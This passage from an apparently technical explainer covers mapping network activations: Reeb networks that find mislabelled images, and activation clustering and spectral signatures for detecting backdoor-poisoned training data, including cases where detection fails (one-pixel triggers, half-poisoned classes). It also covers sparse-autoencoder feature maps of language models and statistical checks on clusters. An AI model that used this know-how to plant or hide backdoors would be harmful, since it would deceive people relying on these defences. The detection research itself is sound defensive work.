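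The software then splits the images into overlapping groups. It takes a connected piece of the graph, finds the class whose values vary most within that piece, and divides the range of those values in half. It extends one half slightly, typically by 1%, so that some images can fall into both. Within each half, each set of images still connected through links becomes a new piece. The software repeats this process on each new piece until the pieces are small enough. The limit for photographs was 25 images.

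Each final piece becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes that share an image. This leaves many tiny fragments, so the software merges nodes of five images or fewer into nearby ones and adds edges to connect small groups of nodes to the rest. Much like a minimum spanning tree algorithm, it uses the shortest available links. A link is short if the two images have similar smoothed values for every class. The merging makes the graph easier to read, but a group of four mislabelled images can't remain a separate node.

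### Estimating errors without the true labels

Liu and colleagues also estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong, without using the image's true label. They give every training image a score of 1 for its own label and let the scores spread along the links in the Reeb network, using the same averaging rule as before. They rescale each image's scores to add up to 1. The estimated error is 1 minus the score for the predicted class. If the prediction is "gas pump" but the scores are 0.2 for "gas pump" and 0.8 for "cassette player", the estimated error is 0.8.

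On an artificial dataset of three classes arranged in a spiral, these estimates identified the classifier's mistakes with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the classifier's own uncertainty. But the estimates rely on nearby training labels, so they could be misleading where most of those labels are wrong.

### Cars labelled "cassette player"

Imagenette is a collection of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. While exploring the "gas pump" part of its Reeb network, Liu and colleagues found seven car photographs labelled "cassette player". They suspect that the pictures came from car advertisements that mentioned a cassette player.

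Looking through the classifier's mistakes would probably not have exposed this group. Liu and colleagues trained 100 classifiers in the same way, and on average each misclassified only 1.3 of the seven images, presumably because it had learned the wrong labels. In 74 of the 100 Reeb networks, all seven images lay close together in one connected piece, with some neighbours from another class. In the other 26, four to six of the images did. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images met the same conditions.

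The result is stable, but Liu and colleagues were testing for a group they had already found, and random images rarely lie close together anyway. The test doesn't show how often an investigator would notice an unknown group, or how many other compact groups near a class boundary would be harmless.

Some mixtures of labels occur because the categories themselves overlap, and correcting individual labels wouldn't fix that. For example, when Liu and colleagues mapped a network that sorts Amazon products, "routers" overlapped with "networking products", which include routers.

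### Testing the method on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays allowed a better test because experts had checked some of the labels. Software had extracted the labels for the collection's 112,120 images from radiologists' reports. Radiologists relabelled 810 of the test images and judged that 222 of the original labels were wrong about whether the X-ray was normal.

For each image, Liu and colleagues compared the estimated error with the error implied by the original label. Suppose the classifier predicts that an X-ray is abnormal, with an estimated error of 0.1, but the X-ray is labelled "normal". The prediction doesn't match the label, so the error implied by the label is 1. The difference is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the method flags the label.

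The method flagged 265 labels, and the radiologists' judgements confirmed that 138 of them, about half, were wrong. These made up 62% of all the wrong labels. Checking 265 images at random would have found about 73 wrong labels. The method's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a simpler method based on the classifier's confidence. This is good enough to decide which X-rays a radiologist should recheck first, but not to correct labels automatically.

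In the connected piece of the graph with the most wrong labels, 14 of the 17 alarms were correct, but pieces with no wrong labels produced 33 false alarms.

### Speed, and a comparison with t-SNE and UMAP

Liu and colleagues processed 1.3 million ImageNet images in 7.24 hours on a large server, using 2,000 lenses to compare two classifiers with 1,000 classes each. The graph had 63,239 nodes in 3,395 separate pieces, far too many for a person to inspect one by one. They used it mainly to see where the newer classifier did better. The run therefore shows that the method can handle a large dataset, but not how well it finds wrong labels in one.

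On four smaller datasets, the method was 2 to 15 times faster than t-SNE and 2 to 8 times faster than UMAP. Liu and colleagues found similarities between the Reeb network and the t-SNE and UMAP pictures, but they argue that the Reeb network loses less information because it doesn't reduce the data to two dimensions. In data on variants of the gene BRCA1, the Reeb network kept variants from the same section of the gene together better than t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP did better with ten dimensions than with two, which supports their explanation.

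They didn't test whether people could have found the mislabelled cars on a t-SNE or UMAP plot coloured by label. They tried ordinary Mapper with DBSCAN, but its graph did not reveal the cars. This method lost about 28% of the images, either in tiny fragments or as discarded noise.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues developed activation clustering to find poisoned data. In their example, doctored stop signs are labelled as speed limit signs. The network has learned to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, but not one speed limit sign from another. In the network's activations, the doctored signs should therefore differ more from the genuine speed limit signs than those differ from one another.

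An investigator trains a network on the suspect data, runs the same data through it and keeps the activation vectors from the last hidden layer. The method examines one class at a time, so it compares the doctored signs only with other examples labelled "speed limit". Chen and colleagues reduce the vectors to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. They found this worked better than PCA. Then k-means divides the class into two clusters.

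Because k-means also divides clean classes, the investigator needs a rule for deciding whether a cluster is poisoned. The fastest rule compares cluster sizes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes often split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which was at most 0.11 for clean classes and at least 0.15 for most poisoned ones. But a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poisoned images.

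The best rule in these tests was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the removed images. The investigator divides the number of images classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other label, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the ratio is below 1. One poisoned cluster contained 9s labelled as 0s. The new network classified 90% of them as 9s and 1% as 0s, a ratio of about 0.01. Ratios were at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The drawback is that the method requires training another network.

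Activation clustering's results in 2018 looked almost perfect. With 10% of a collection of handwritten digits poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up word at the end. It also worked when a class contained natural subgroups, with 99.9% accuracy on a class that combined 7s, 8s and 9s with poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s.

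### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a test that requires no picture or clustering algorithm. For each class, the software subtracts the average activation vector from each example's vector and finds the direction of greatest variance, which is the first axis of a PCA plot of the class. Each example's score is the square of its position along that axis. The investigator estimates the largest number of poisoned examples an attacker could have added. The software removes 1.5 times that number from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch.

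Suppose a class contains 100 images and the layer has two neurons. Of the 90 clean images, half have the activation vector (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). The ten poisoned images have (5, 0). The average is (0.5, 0), and the variance is 2.25 along the first axis and 0.9 along the second, so the software scores the images along the first. Each clean image scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and each poisoned one scores (5 − 0.5)² = 20.25. If the investigator allows for ten poisoned images, the software removes 15 images, ten poisoned and five clean.

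Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart. If 1% is poisoned, they must be about 24.5 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the averages are only 5 standard deviations apart, and the test still works.

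In experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images with the trigger. After the method removed suspicious images and retrained the network, the trigger caused almost no more errors than in a network trained on clean data. Applying the same test to the raw pixels didn't work. The lengths of the activation vectors weren't enough either, because those of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. TopoAct uses this length as its lens, so the lens alone would not separate the two groups.

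The spectral method removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, including clean ones. It doesn't establish whether a dataset is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) points out.

### When poisoned data do not form a separate cluster

A subtle trigger may not produce a clear cluster. Guo and colleagues describe work by Xiang and colleagues, who found that k-means separated poisoned images poorly when the trigger was a single pixel in CIFAR-10 photographs. Xiang and colleagues instead used a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and can choose their number automatically. They then blurred the images in each cluster. Blurring largely removes a one-pixel trigger, so the network usually assigned the poisoned images to their true class. This method caught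 96% to 99% of the poisoned images, but the blurring step relies on the trigger being tiny.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examines triggers that nobody planted, so there are no poisoned training examples to find. The researchers searched 56 networks trained on clean data and found 315 patterns that work like backdoors. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the image, which made a classifier assign about 94% of ImageNet's validation photographs to the same wrong class. The silhouette scores for clean and triggered inputs overlapped, and the researchers think this is because the patterns exploit features the network normally uses.

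Some planted backdoors also avoid separation in activation space.

One alternative, which doesn't require a separate cluster, compares each training example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in activation space and removes the example if its label differs from the majority's. Guo and colleagues report that this method caught all the poisoned images and kept more than 95% of the clean ones in a CIFAR-10 test against one kind of poisoning. The error estimates in a Reeb network use a similar principle.

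### Recent evaluations

Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested them on models that process program code and found better settings than the usual ones in over two thirds of the attack scenarios. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It also assumes that a trigger makes poisoned examples more similar to one another than to clean examples of the same class.

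Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods against a simple trigger, a bright 3×3-pixel square near the corner of the image. The images were small chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Share of all images poisoned | Share of the target class poisoned | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUC of spectral signatures |
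|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

In the last row, both methods failed, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images. Combining their scores didn't help.

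Clustering probably failed because Tamang's software flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means relabelling 5,000 images as a class that already has 5,000 clean ones, so half of that class is poisoned. The two clusters may have matched the clean and poisoned images well, but Tamang didn't check.

Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula suggests a possible reason. If the earlier example had 50 clean and 50 poisoned images, the average would be (2.5, 0), halfway between the groups. Every image would then score 2.5² = 6.25, even though the groups would be as far apart as before and clearly separated on a PCA plot. An investigator using the plot would still have to look at the images to find out which group was poisoned.

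Activation clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. Tamang trained five networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seed. The method flagged nothing for three of them, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images for the other two. Tamang suggests that near-duplicates or natural subgroups might explain this, but the cause is unknown. The study is a single-author preprint, and because it used a small network, the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

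## How are language models mapped?

Researchers map language models with the same layouts and graphs they use for image classifiers. A dot on these maps can stand for a word in a sentence, a feature that another network learned, or a written description of such a feature. Closeness between dots means something different in each case. Language models also produce some conspicuous groups that are unrelated to the meaning of the text.

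### One vector for every token and layer

Each token has its own activation vector at every layer, so the number of vectors grows quickly. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) records six vectors per token in each block of LLaMA-7B. Its UMAP plots use only two of the six, from 22 middle blocks, and leave out the first token. A single passage of 2,048 tokens still produces 90,068 vectors.

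A token's vector depends on both the token and its context. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, the context is the earlier tokens, while in BERT it also includes the later ones. A map can therefore separate different uses of the same word. For example, the BERT graphs separated "in" for time from "in" for place.

Other groups come from the architecture. Each block contains an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Ning and colleagues found that the two components' outputs occupied separate regions on PCA and UMAP plots of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, and the split appeared in every UMAP run. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and these vectors form a helix on the PCA plots. Someone who coloured the dots only by topic could wrongly conclude that either pattern reveals something about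 language.

Maps of language models show the sentences associated with a dot, or a short explanation that another language model has written after reading them. They have no direct counterpart to the synthetic icons of an activation atlas, because feature visualisation makes those icons by adjusting an image in tiny steps, and a word can't be changed gradually into another word.

### Sparse autoencoders

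Many maps of language models show learned features instead of tokens. A model can represent more concepts than a layer has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to separate these concepts. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe it with two formulas:

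z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

Here h is the activation vector, z contains one number for each feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, f is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and g often leaves its input unchanged. There are many more features than neurons, but training makes most of z zero for any one token. Each column of W_d is a feature's direction in activation space.

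Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation vector (3, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so z is (0, 0, 5) and only one feature is active. Without the third direction, it would need two features, with activations of 3 and 4.

Some autoencoders limit the number of active features by penalizing the sum of the numbers in z. Others use TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Neither method names the features, so investigators read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or use a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

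### What a dot can stand for

On a map of token activations, each dot is a token in its context, and two dots lie close together if the model represents their tokens similarly. An isolated dot is an unusual token or an ordinary token in an unusual context.

A map of feature directions plots features instead of texts. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) made one in *Beyond Accuracy* for classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They applied UMAP to the columns of W_d, scaled to equal length, and assigned each feature to the topic on which it was most active on average. Neighbouring features on such a map push the activation vector in similar directions, but they need not be active on the same posts. An isolated feature may be active in thousands of posts.

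On a map of explanations, each dot is a feature, placed according to the text that describes it. A separate embedding model converts each description into a vector, and similar descriptions end up close together. Two features with almost the same description are neighbours even if their directions are at right angles.

Researchers can also map a token by its feature activations, the numbers in z, instead of its neuron activations. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder in which a fifth of the features had to stay similar from one token to the next. They then made t-SNE plots of the last 20 tokens of exam questions. The tokens clustered by question and subject when plotted using these features, but more by part of speech when plotted using the remaining features. Simple classifiers trained directly on the feature activations confirmed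 the pattern. An investigator looking for texts on an unexpected topic could therefore miss them by mapping only the remaining features.

### Concept Explorer

Marcílio-Jr and Eler built Concept Explorer to search tens of thousands of features without reading them one by one. They ran about 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small language model, and used an existing autoencoder for it. For each of 36,864 features, they collected the 16 contexts in which it was most active. GPT5-mini wrote a short explanation from these contexts, and an embedding model converted the explanation into a vector.

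The layout method, HUMAP, is a version of UMAP with several levels of detail. It simulates random walks along the links of the neighbour graph and selects the most visited points as landmarks. Only the landmarks appear on the next, coarser level, where each represents a set of points from the level below, called its region of influence. A user can select a landmark and lay out its region separately. In one example, a landmark for symbols and markers expanded into 20 features, including groups for programming terms and list separators.

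Concept Explorer offers three signals for finding rare concepts. A point far from any dense group may be an outlier, a small region of influence often indicates a specialised feature, and the similarity of explanations helps the user filter out duplicates. Marcílio-Jr and Eler followed a small region and found a feature for dashes and list markers within a larger group of punctuation features.

All three signals depend on the explanations, so they measure how unusual a feature's description is, not how rarely the feature is active. A feature for dashes, for example, can have an unusual description even though dashes are common in text. If GPT5-mini misdescribes a feature, the feature lands in the wrong place on the map, and a vague description can hide it among hundreds of others. The explanations also cover only the 16 strongest contexts, although a feature may be weakly active in quite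 different texts. UMAP can also put a remote point inside a cluster, which makes the distance signal less reliable.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler list "placeholder markers" with double angle brackets among the concepts they found, but this group may come from the explanation process. The prompt put these brackets around a token to show GPT5-mini that it had activated the feature. Several of the resulting explanations describe the brackets as part of the original text. One describes a feature that captures interface commands highlighted with double angle brackets, and another mentions emojis and arrows placed inside them. Some of the texts may have contained such brackets, but the prompt is a more likely source.

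The evidence for Concept Explorer is this one case study by its makers. They didn't test whether other people found rare features faster with it than by searching, or whether the features found with it affected the model's answers.

### SAE Semantic Explorer

Yan and colleagues argue against showing every feature at once, because many are low-quality or respond to several unrelated concepts. In their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, the user loads a list of concepts. The software retrieves features whose explanations match a concept with a cosine similarity above 0.5, then maps those features by their directions. The explanations used to select the features do not affect their positions on the map.

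They applied the tool to Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with 26 layers and about 65,000 available features per layer. One list contained 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another contained 1,683 academic subjects. A UMAP plot and a Ball Mapper graph show the same features side by side. By default, the software shrinks the radius of the balls by 10% at a time until no node has more than five features. After seven reductions, the radius is less than half its original size, so some isolated nodes may appear only because of the five-feature limit.

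One Ball Mapper node contains three features related to music albums. Two of them are each other's true nearest neighbours, but UMAP distorts how close they are. In the middle layers, the UMAP plot of everyday concepts shows two major clusters, while the Ball Mapper graph shows several smaller ones. Another node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, on the boundary between food and animals.

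A search for "fox" consistently retrieved features related to Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. The model may store the channel's name near the animal's. But the map contains only features that match the loaded concepts, so it may have lacked features for other broadcasters that could have been closer to Fox News.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic explanations, and they present only a few representative cases. The list of concepts also limits the search for anomalies. A feature that matches nothing on the list never appears on the map, so the tool is better suited to examining a suspected anomaly than to finding an unexpected one.

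### Testing the explanation of a node

Language models can also explain the nodes of a Mapper graph. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Mapper*, do this for graphs of token activations, in a tool that they first presented in a 2025 version of the paper. A language model reads the tokens in a node, along with their sentences, and summarises what they have in common. The software then tests the summary in four steps:

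1. For each token, the language model writes five altered sentences, each of which changes one other word and keeps the token itself.
2. The software computes the token's activation vector in the altered sentences. It keeps an alteration only if the new vector's average distance to the node's vectors is below the average distance between the node's own vectors.
3. The language model writes a new summary from the altered sentences that remain.
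4. The software converts both summaries into vectors and reports their cosine similarity as a consistency score.

A high score means that the explanation is stable, but Yan and colleagues stress that it is not necessarily correct. A summary such as "nouns in formal sentences" would still hold after almost any change of wording, and one expert who tried the tool found the explanations mostly accurate but rather generic. The second step also discards the changes that move a token out of its node, although these would best show what the node depends on. Yan and colleagues suggest studying them in future.

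Six experts used the tool, and the researchers examined 26 of their attempts to interpret part of a graph. In about half of these, the expert had no hypothesis before reading the model's explanation. One expert could not interpret a node with words such as "continue", "remain" and "account". After checking the sentences, he accepted the suggestion that it contained verbs for ongoing states in an economic context. Another expert said they would not read an explanation with a very low score. Skipping such explanations saves time but could hide anomalies, because a node whose members share something unexpected may well receive unstable explanations.

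The study also illustrates how much the number of groups depends on the map. In layer 4 of a fine-tuned BERT, a PCA plot shows "my", "your" and "our" mixed together on one side and "her", "his" and "their" on the other. UMAP splits the same six words into five largely separate clusters. The Mapper graph shows one connected piece that gradually divides into a node for each word.

So far, the tool has been used only for models like BERT. In models like GPT and Llama, a token's vector doesn't depend on the words after it, so changing a later word would test nothing. Yan and colleagues leave adapting the tool to these models for future work.

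### Massive activations

Some groups on a map of tokens come from massive activations, a few values far larger than the others in a layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur in two other dimensions and only at the first token, whatever that token is. Some models also have them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

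These values stay almost constant across most middle layers and from one text to another. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers showed that the exact text hardly matters. Setting the values to zero severely damages the model's performance, but replacing them with their average does little harm.

A token's position is the main trigger for very long vectors. Ning and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA every token in their vocabularies, one at a time, as the start of a text. In LLaMA, the vast majority produced very long vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports the same for nearly all the models it covers, and the tokens that are exceptions are mostly rare characters from little-used scripts. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention output depends only on itself. Full stops and line breaks end up similarly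 isolated.

A small calculation shows what this does to a map. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and the vectors of two ordinary tokens typically differ by 0.5 at each neuron. Their Euclidean distance is √(4,096 × 0.25) = 32. Now suppose that the first token of every text has an extra 1,000 at two of the neurons. Its distance from an ordinary token is

√(1,000² + 1,000² + 32²) ≈ 1,415

while two first tokens are still only 32 apart, because the large values cancel. "The" at the start of a recipe and "Yesterday" at the start of a news report would therefore form a tight group, 44 times as far from everything else as ordinary tokens are from one another. The group would be compact and well separated, with a silhouette score of about 0.98, but it would reflect only the position of the tokens.

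The same tokens can dominate a PCA plot. If each text has 128 tokens, the first tokens make up 1/128 of the data and add a variance of about 15,500 along one direction. Ordinary differences between tokens add a total variance of only 512, spread over thousands of directions, so one axis would carry about 97% of the total variance. The first tokens would also distort a Mapper graph that uses vector length as its lens. With 50 equal intervals between the shortest and longest vectors, nearly all the ordinary tokens could fall into a single interval.

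Cosine similarity keeps the large values from stretching the scale, but the first tokens still form a group because they point in almost the same direction. Ning and colleagues often left them out, which works for some models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that leaving out the first position in Llama-3.1-8B cuts the share of variance along the first PCA axis from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%, so an investigator has to check the axis again after removing the first tokens.

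Vision models can have the same problem. Delisle and Tan found that one axis accounted for 96.2% of the variance between image patches in DINOv2. Register tokens reduced that share to about 4%.

### Features that another training run does not find

A map of features is useful only if the features belong to the language model and aren't accidents of training the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with a penalty on the sum of the activations.

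*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while the unstable ones mostly respond to infrequent details of spelling or form. Groups of unstable features also tend to cover the same region of activation space in each run but divide it differently.

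This complicates the search for rare features on a map. Concept Explorer's signals should highlight a feature for an unusual punctuation mark, for example, but training with another seed might not produce that feature.

Delisle and Tan found that massive activations make some of the most prominent features unstable. They trained TopK autoencoders on ten language models and ranked each feature by how much the model's predictions worsened without it. They counted a feature as matched if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important features on average had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

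An autoencoder can rebuild a large value along one axis in many ways. For example, one feature with direction (1, 0) can produce the target (10, 0) exactly. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also produce it, each with an activation of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run could learn (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with activations of 6.25. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does little to determine which solution a run learns. Removing one feature from a pair leaves nothing to cancel the other's second coordinate, which damages the reconstruction and makes the removed feature look important.

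A penalty on the sum of the activations favours the single feature, whose activation is 10, over pairs whose activations total 16.7 and 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 autoencoders, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

These results are consistent with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for important features to be more stable. The tendency reverses only among the most important features, which is still a problem for maps that highlight them.

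Massive activations can also make an autoencoder look more accurate than it is. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant axis. Nearly all the remaining differences between tokens, including most of what an investigator would want to map, lie outside that axis.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant axis before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, leaving out the few features partly aligned with the axis, at most 4% of the total, works about as well. Neither remedy makes the whole set of features stable. Even after the axis was separated, only 44–68% of all features recurred. Gemma 2 2B, the model in SAE Semantic Explorer, was one of the two least affected models.

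### A search for the cause of an outlier

None of these studies traced an anomaly on a language model map to a confirmed cause. Ning and colleagues came closest. On some of their UMAP plots of LLaMA, a few dots were so far from the rest that all the others were squeezed into a small area.

They had already excluded the first tokens and used cosine distance, so long vectors could not be the cause. Very short vectors can point in almost random directions, but the shortest vector had a length of 0.87 (the median was 5.73), which they considered too long for that explanation.

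They then searched 15 of their 64 passages for the outliers and found some in two. One passage contained recipes and had a single outlier, the MLP output in block 20 for the full stop after the heading "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, all from the attention output of block 19. Of these, 134 were for vertical bars and three were for a token made of dashes and a plus sign, but other instances of the same tokens in the passage were not outliers.

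UMAP put two unrelated kinds of outlier, the full stop and the vertical bars, in almost the same place on the map. In activation space, the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, while the bars had similarities of around 0.9 with one another.

The outliers also depended on how many vectors Ning and colleagues used to fit the layout. With 100,000, many plots had none, while with 500,000 nearly every plot had extreme ones. The smaller samples probably hadn't just missed a few troublesome vectors, a possibility Ning and colleagues considered. At the rate of 138 outliers in 15 passages, all 64 passages would contain nearly 600, and a random sample of 100,000 from the 5.8 million vectors would include about ten on average. A day of adjusting UMAP's settings didn't remove the problem, and they could not say whether the outliers came from the model or from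 UMAP.

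## How can a suspicious cluster be checked?

An investigator can check a suspicious cluster by examining the activation vectors behind the picture, then the inputs that produced them, and finally the network's behaviour. Each check exposes a different error, so a cluster can pass one and fail the next.

| Check | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Measure the group in activation space | The layout put unrelated points together |
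| Repeat the map with other seeds, settings and samples | The group depends on chance or on one setting |
| Apply the same procedure to data without clusters | The procedure finds groups in anything |
| Look at the inputs | The group consists of duplicates or has an ordinary explanation |
| Change the suspected cause | The inputs share a cue that the network ignores |

### Sixty points among ten thousand

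Suppose a UMAP plot of 10,000 activation vectors shows an island of 60 points. For each of the 60, the investigator finds the 15 nearest neighbours in activation space and counts how many belong to the island. If the 60 were a random selection, about 0.6% of these neighbours (59 / 9,999) would belong to the island on average.

An average share of 80% means that 12 of the 15 neighbours typically belong to the island. The vectors are one another's neighbours, so the group is not an artefact of the layout. With a share of 5%, fewer than one neighbour in 15 belongs to the island. That is still eight times the share expected by chance, so the points are not a random mixture, but the island is largely a product of the layout.

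The average can hide a smaller group. At 5%, the 60 lists of neighbours contain 45 island members in total. Seven vectors that are all in one another's lists would account for 42 of them, and the other 53 points could be strays. Listing the share for each point would reveal such a group.

The share doesn't measure how far the island is from everything else. The impostor datasets that Bergam and colleagues built keep every point's neighbours in the same order while making all the distances nearly equal. A strongly separated island and its barely separated impostor would both score 80%. To tell them apart, the investigator needs a measure that uses the distances themselves, such as a silhouette score computed from the activation vectors.

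### A fairer baseline than chance

Comparing 80% with 0.6% overstates the evidence, because the investigator didn't choose the 60 points at random. UMAP puts neighbours together, so almost any compact patch of the map will exceed 0.6%. Suppose the vectors were spread evenly over a flat sheet, with no clusters. In a round patch of 60 points, an average of about 79% of each point's neighbours would also be in the patch, because only points near the edge would have many neighbours outside it. The figure is lower for data that vary along more directions, because more of a patch lies near its edge, but it can still be far above 0.6%.

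A better baseline comes from artificial data without the suspected kind of group. The investigator generates random vectors with the same average and covariances as the real ones, makes a map, picks the most striking island of about 60 points and calculates its share. If none of 99 such datasets reaches 80%, the real island ranks first among 100, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 100. Whoever picks the islands shouldn't know which map is real. If the layer separates many classes, the classes alone will make the real data look more clustered than a single cloud of random vectors, so generating one cloud per class gives a fairer test for a subgroup within a class.

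Statisticians call the underlying mistake "double dipping". *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that a clustering algorithm forces its groups apart, so a later test on the same data may detect only the separation the algorithm created. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated this by drawing 100 points from a single cloud, using an algorithm to divide them into three clusters, and testing whether two of the clusters had different averages. Over 2,000 such datasets, the standard test gave significant results far too often, even though no real differences existed.

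Their corrected test accounts for how the clusters were selected. In one example, the averages of two clusters are 4 apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The standard test compares 4 with all the distances that chance could produce, while the corrected test compares it only with those of at least 2.8, which makes 4 look much less remarkable. The corrected test works for clusters found by an algorithm with known rules, assuming the noise is independent and bell-shaped. It doesn't directly apply to a cluster that somebody noticed by eye.

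### Using fresh data

Fresh data can solve the problem, but only if the new group is chosen without using the activations. Gao and colleagues also tried clustering one half of a dataset and assigning the points in the other half to the nearest clusters. This still produced false positives, because sorting the new points by position again creates a difference between the groups.

If the island's photographs share a watermark, the investigator can write down the rule "has this watermark", collect 10,000 new photographs and apply the rule by looking only at the pictures. If 60 of them have the watermark, the share expected by chance is again 0.6%, but the comparison is now fair.

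The class of the images can still distort the result. If all 60 watermarked photographs show garbage trucks, they may be neighbours for that reason alone, so the comparison should include only garbage trucks. With 500 photographs of garbage trucks in total, the expected share of watermarked neighbours is 59 / 499, or about 12%, so a share of 15% would be little evidence that the watermark groups them.

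### Repeating the map

Changing the random seed shows whether the island depends on one run's random choices. Leaving out some of the data shows whether it depends on a few particular inputs. The remaining data has to include enough of the island for it to be found. A random sample of 1,000 vectors would contain only about six of the island's 60 points, too few to fill a list of 15 neighbours.

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, recommend testing several kinds of change separately, including resampling, added noise and added outliers. A method that is stable under one kind may be unstable under another. They found that t-SNE can score well on the original data even when small changes to the input substantially alter its clusters. They also stress that a pattern that survives these changes has some support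 but may still be wrong.

Different layout methods may also show different clusters. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) reports that UMAP showed small satellite groups of X-rays that were largely absent with two newer methods, PaCMAP and TriMap, and with a version of t-SNE adjusted to resemble UMAP. The paper presents this as an advantage of UMAP, because the other methods failed to separate the outlying images. That may be right, but confirming it requires examining the X-rays and their neighbours in the original space, because comparing layouts can't show which one is correct.

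### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two standard scores measure how well a layout preserves neighbours. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in activation space. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are close in activation space but not on the map. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic* gives the formulas:

Trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k), for j in Uₖ(i)

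Continuity = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r̂ᵢⱼ − k), for j in Vₖ(i)

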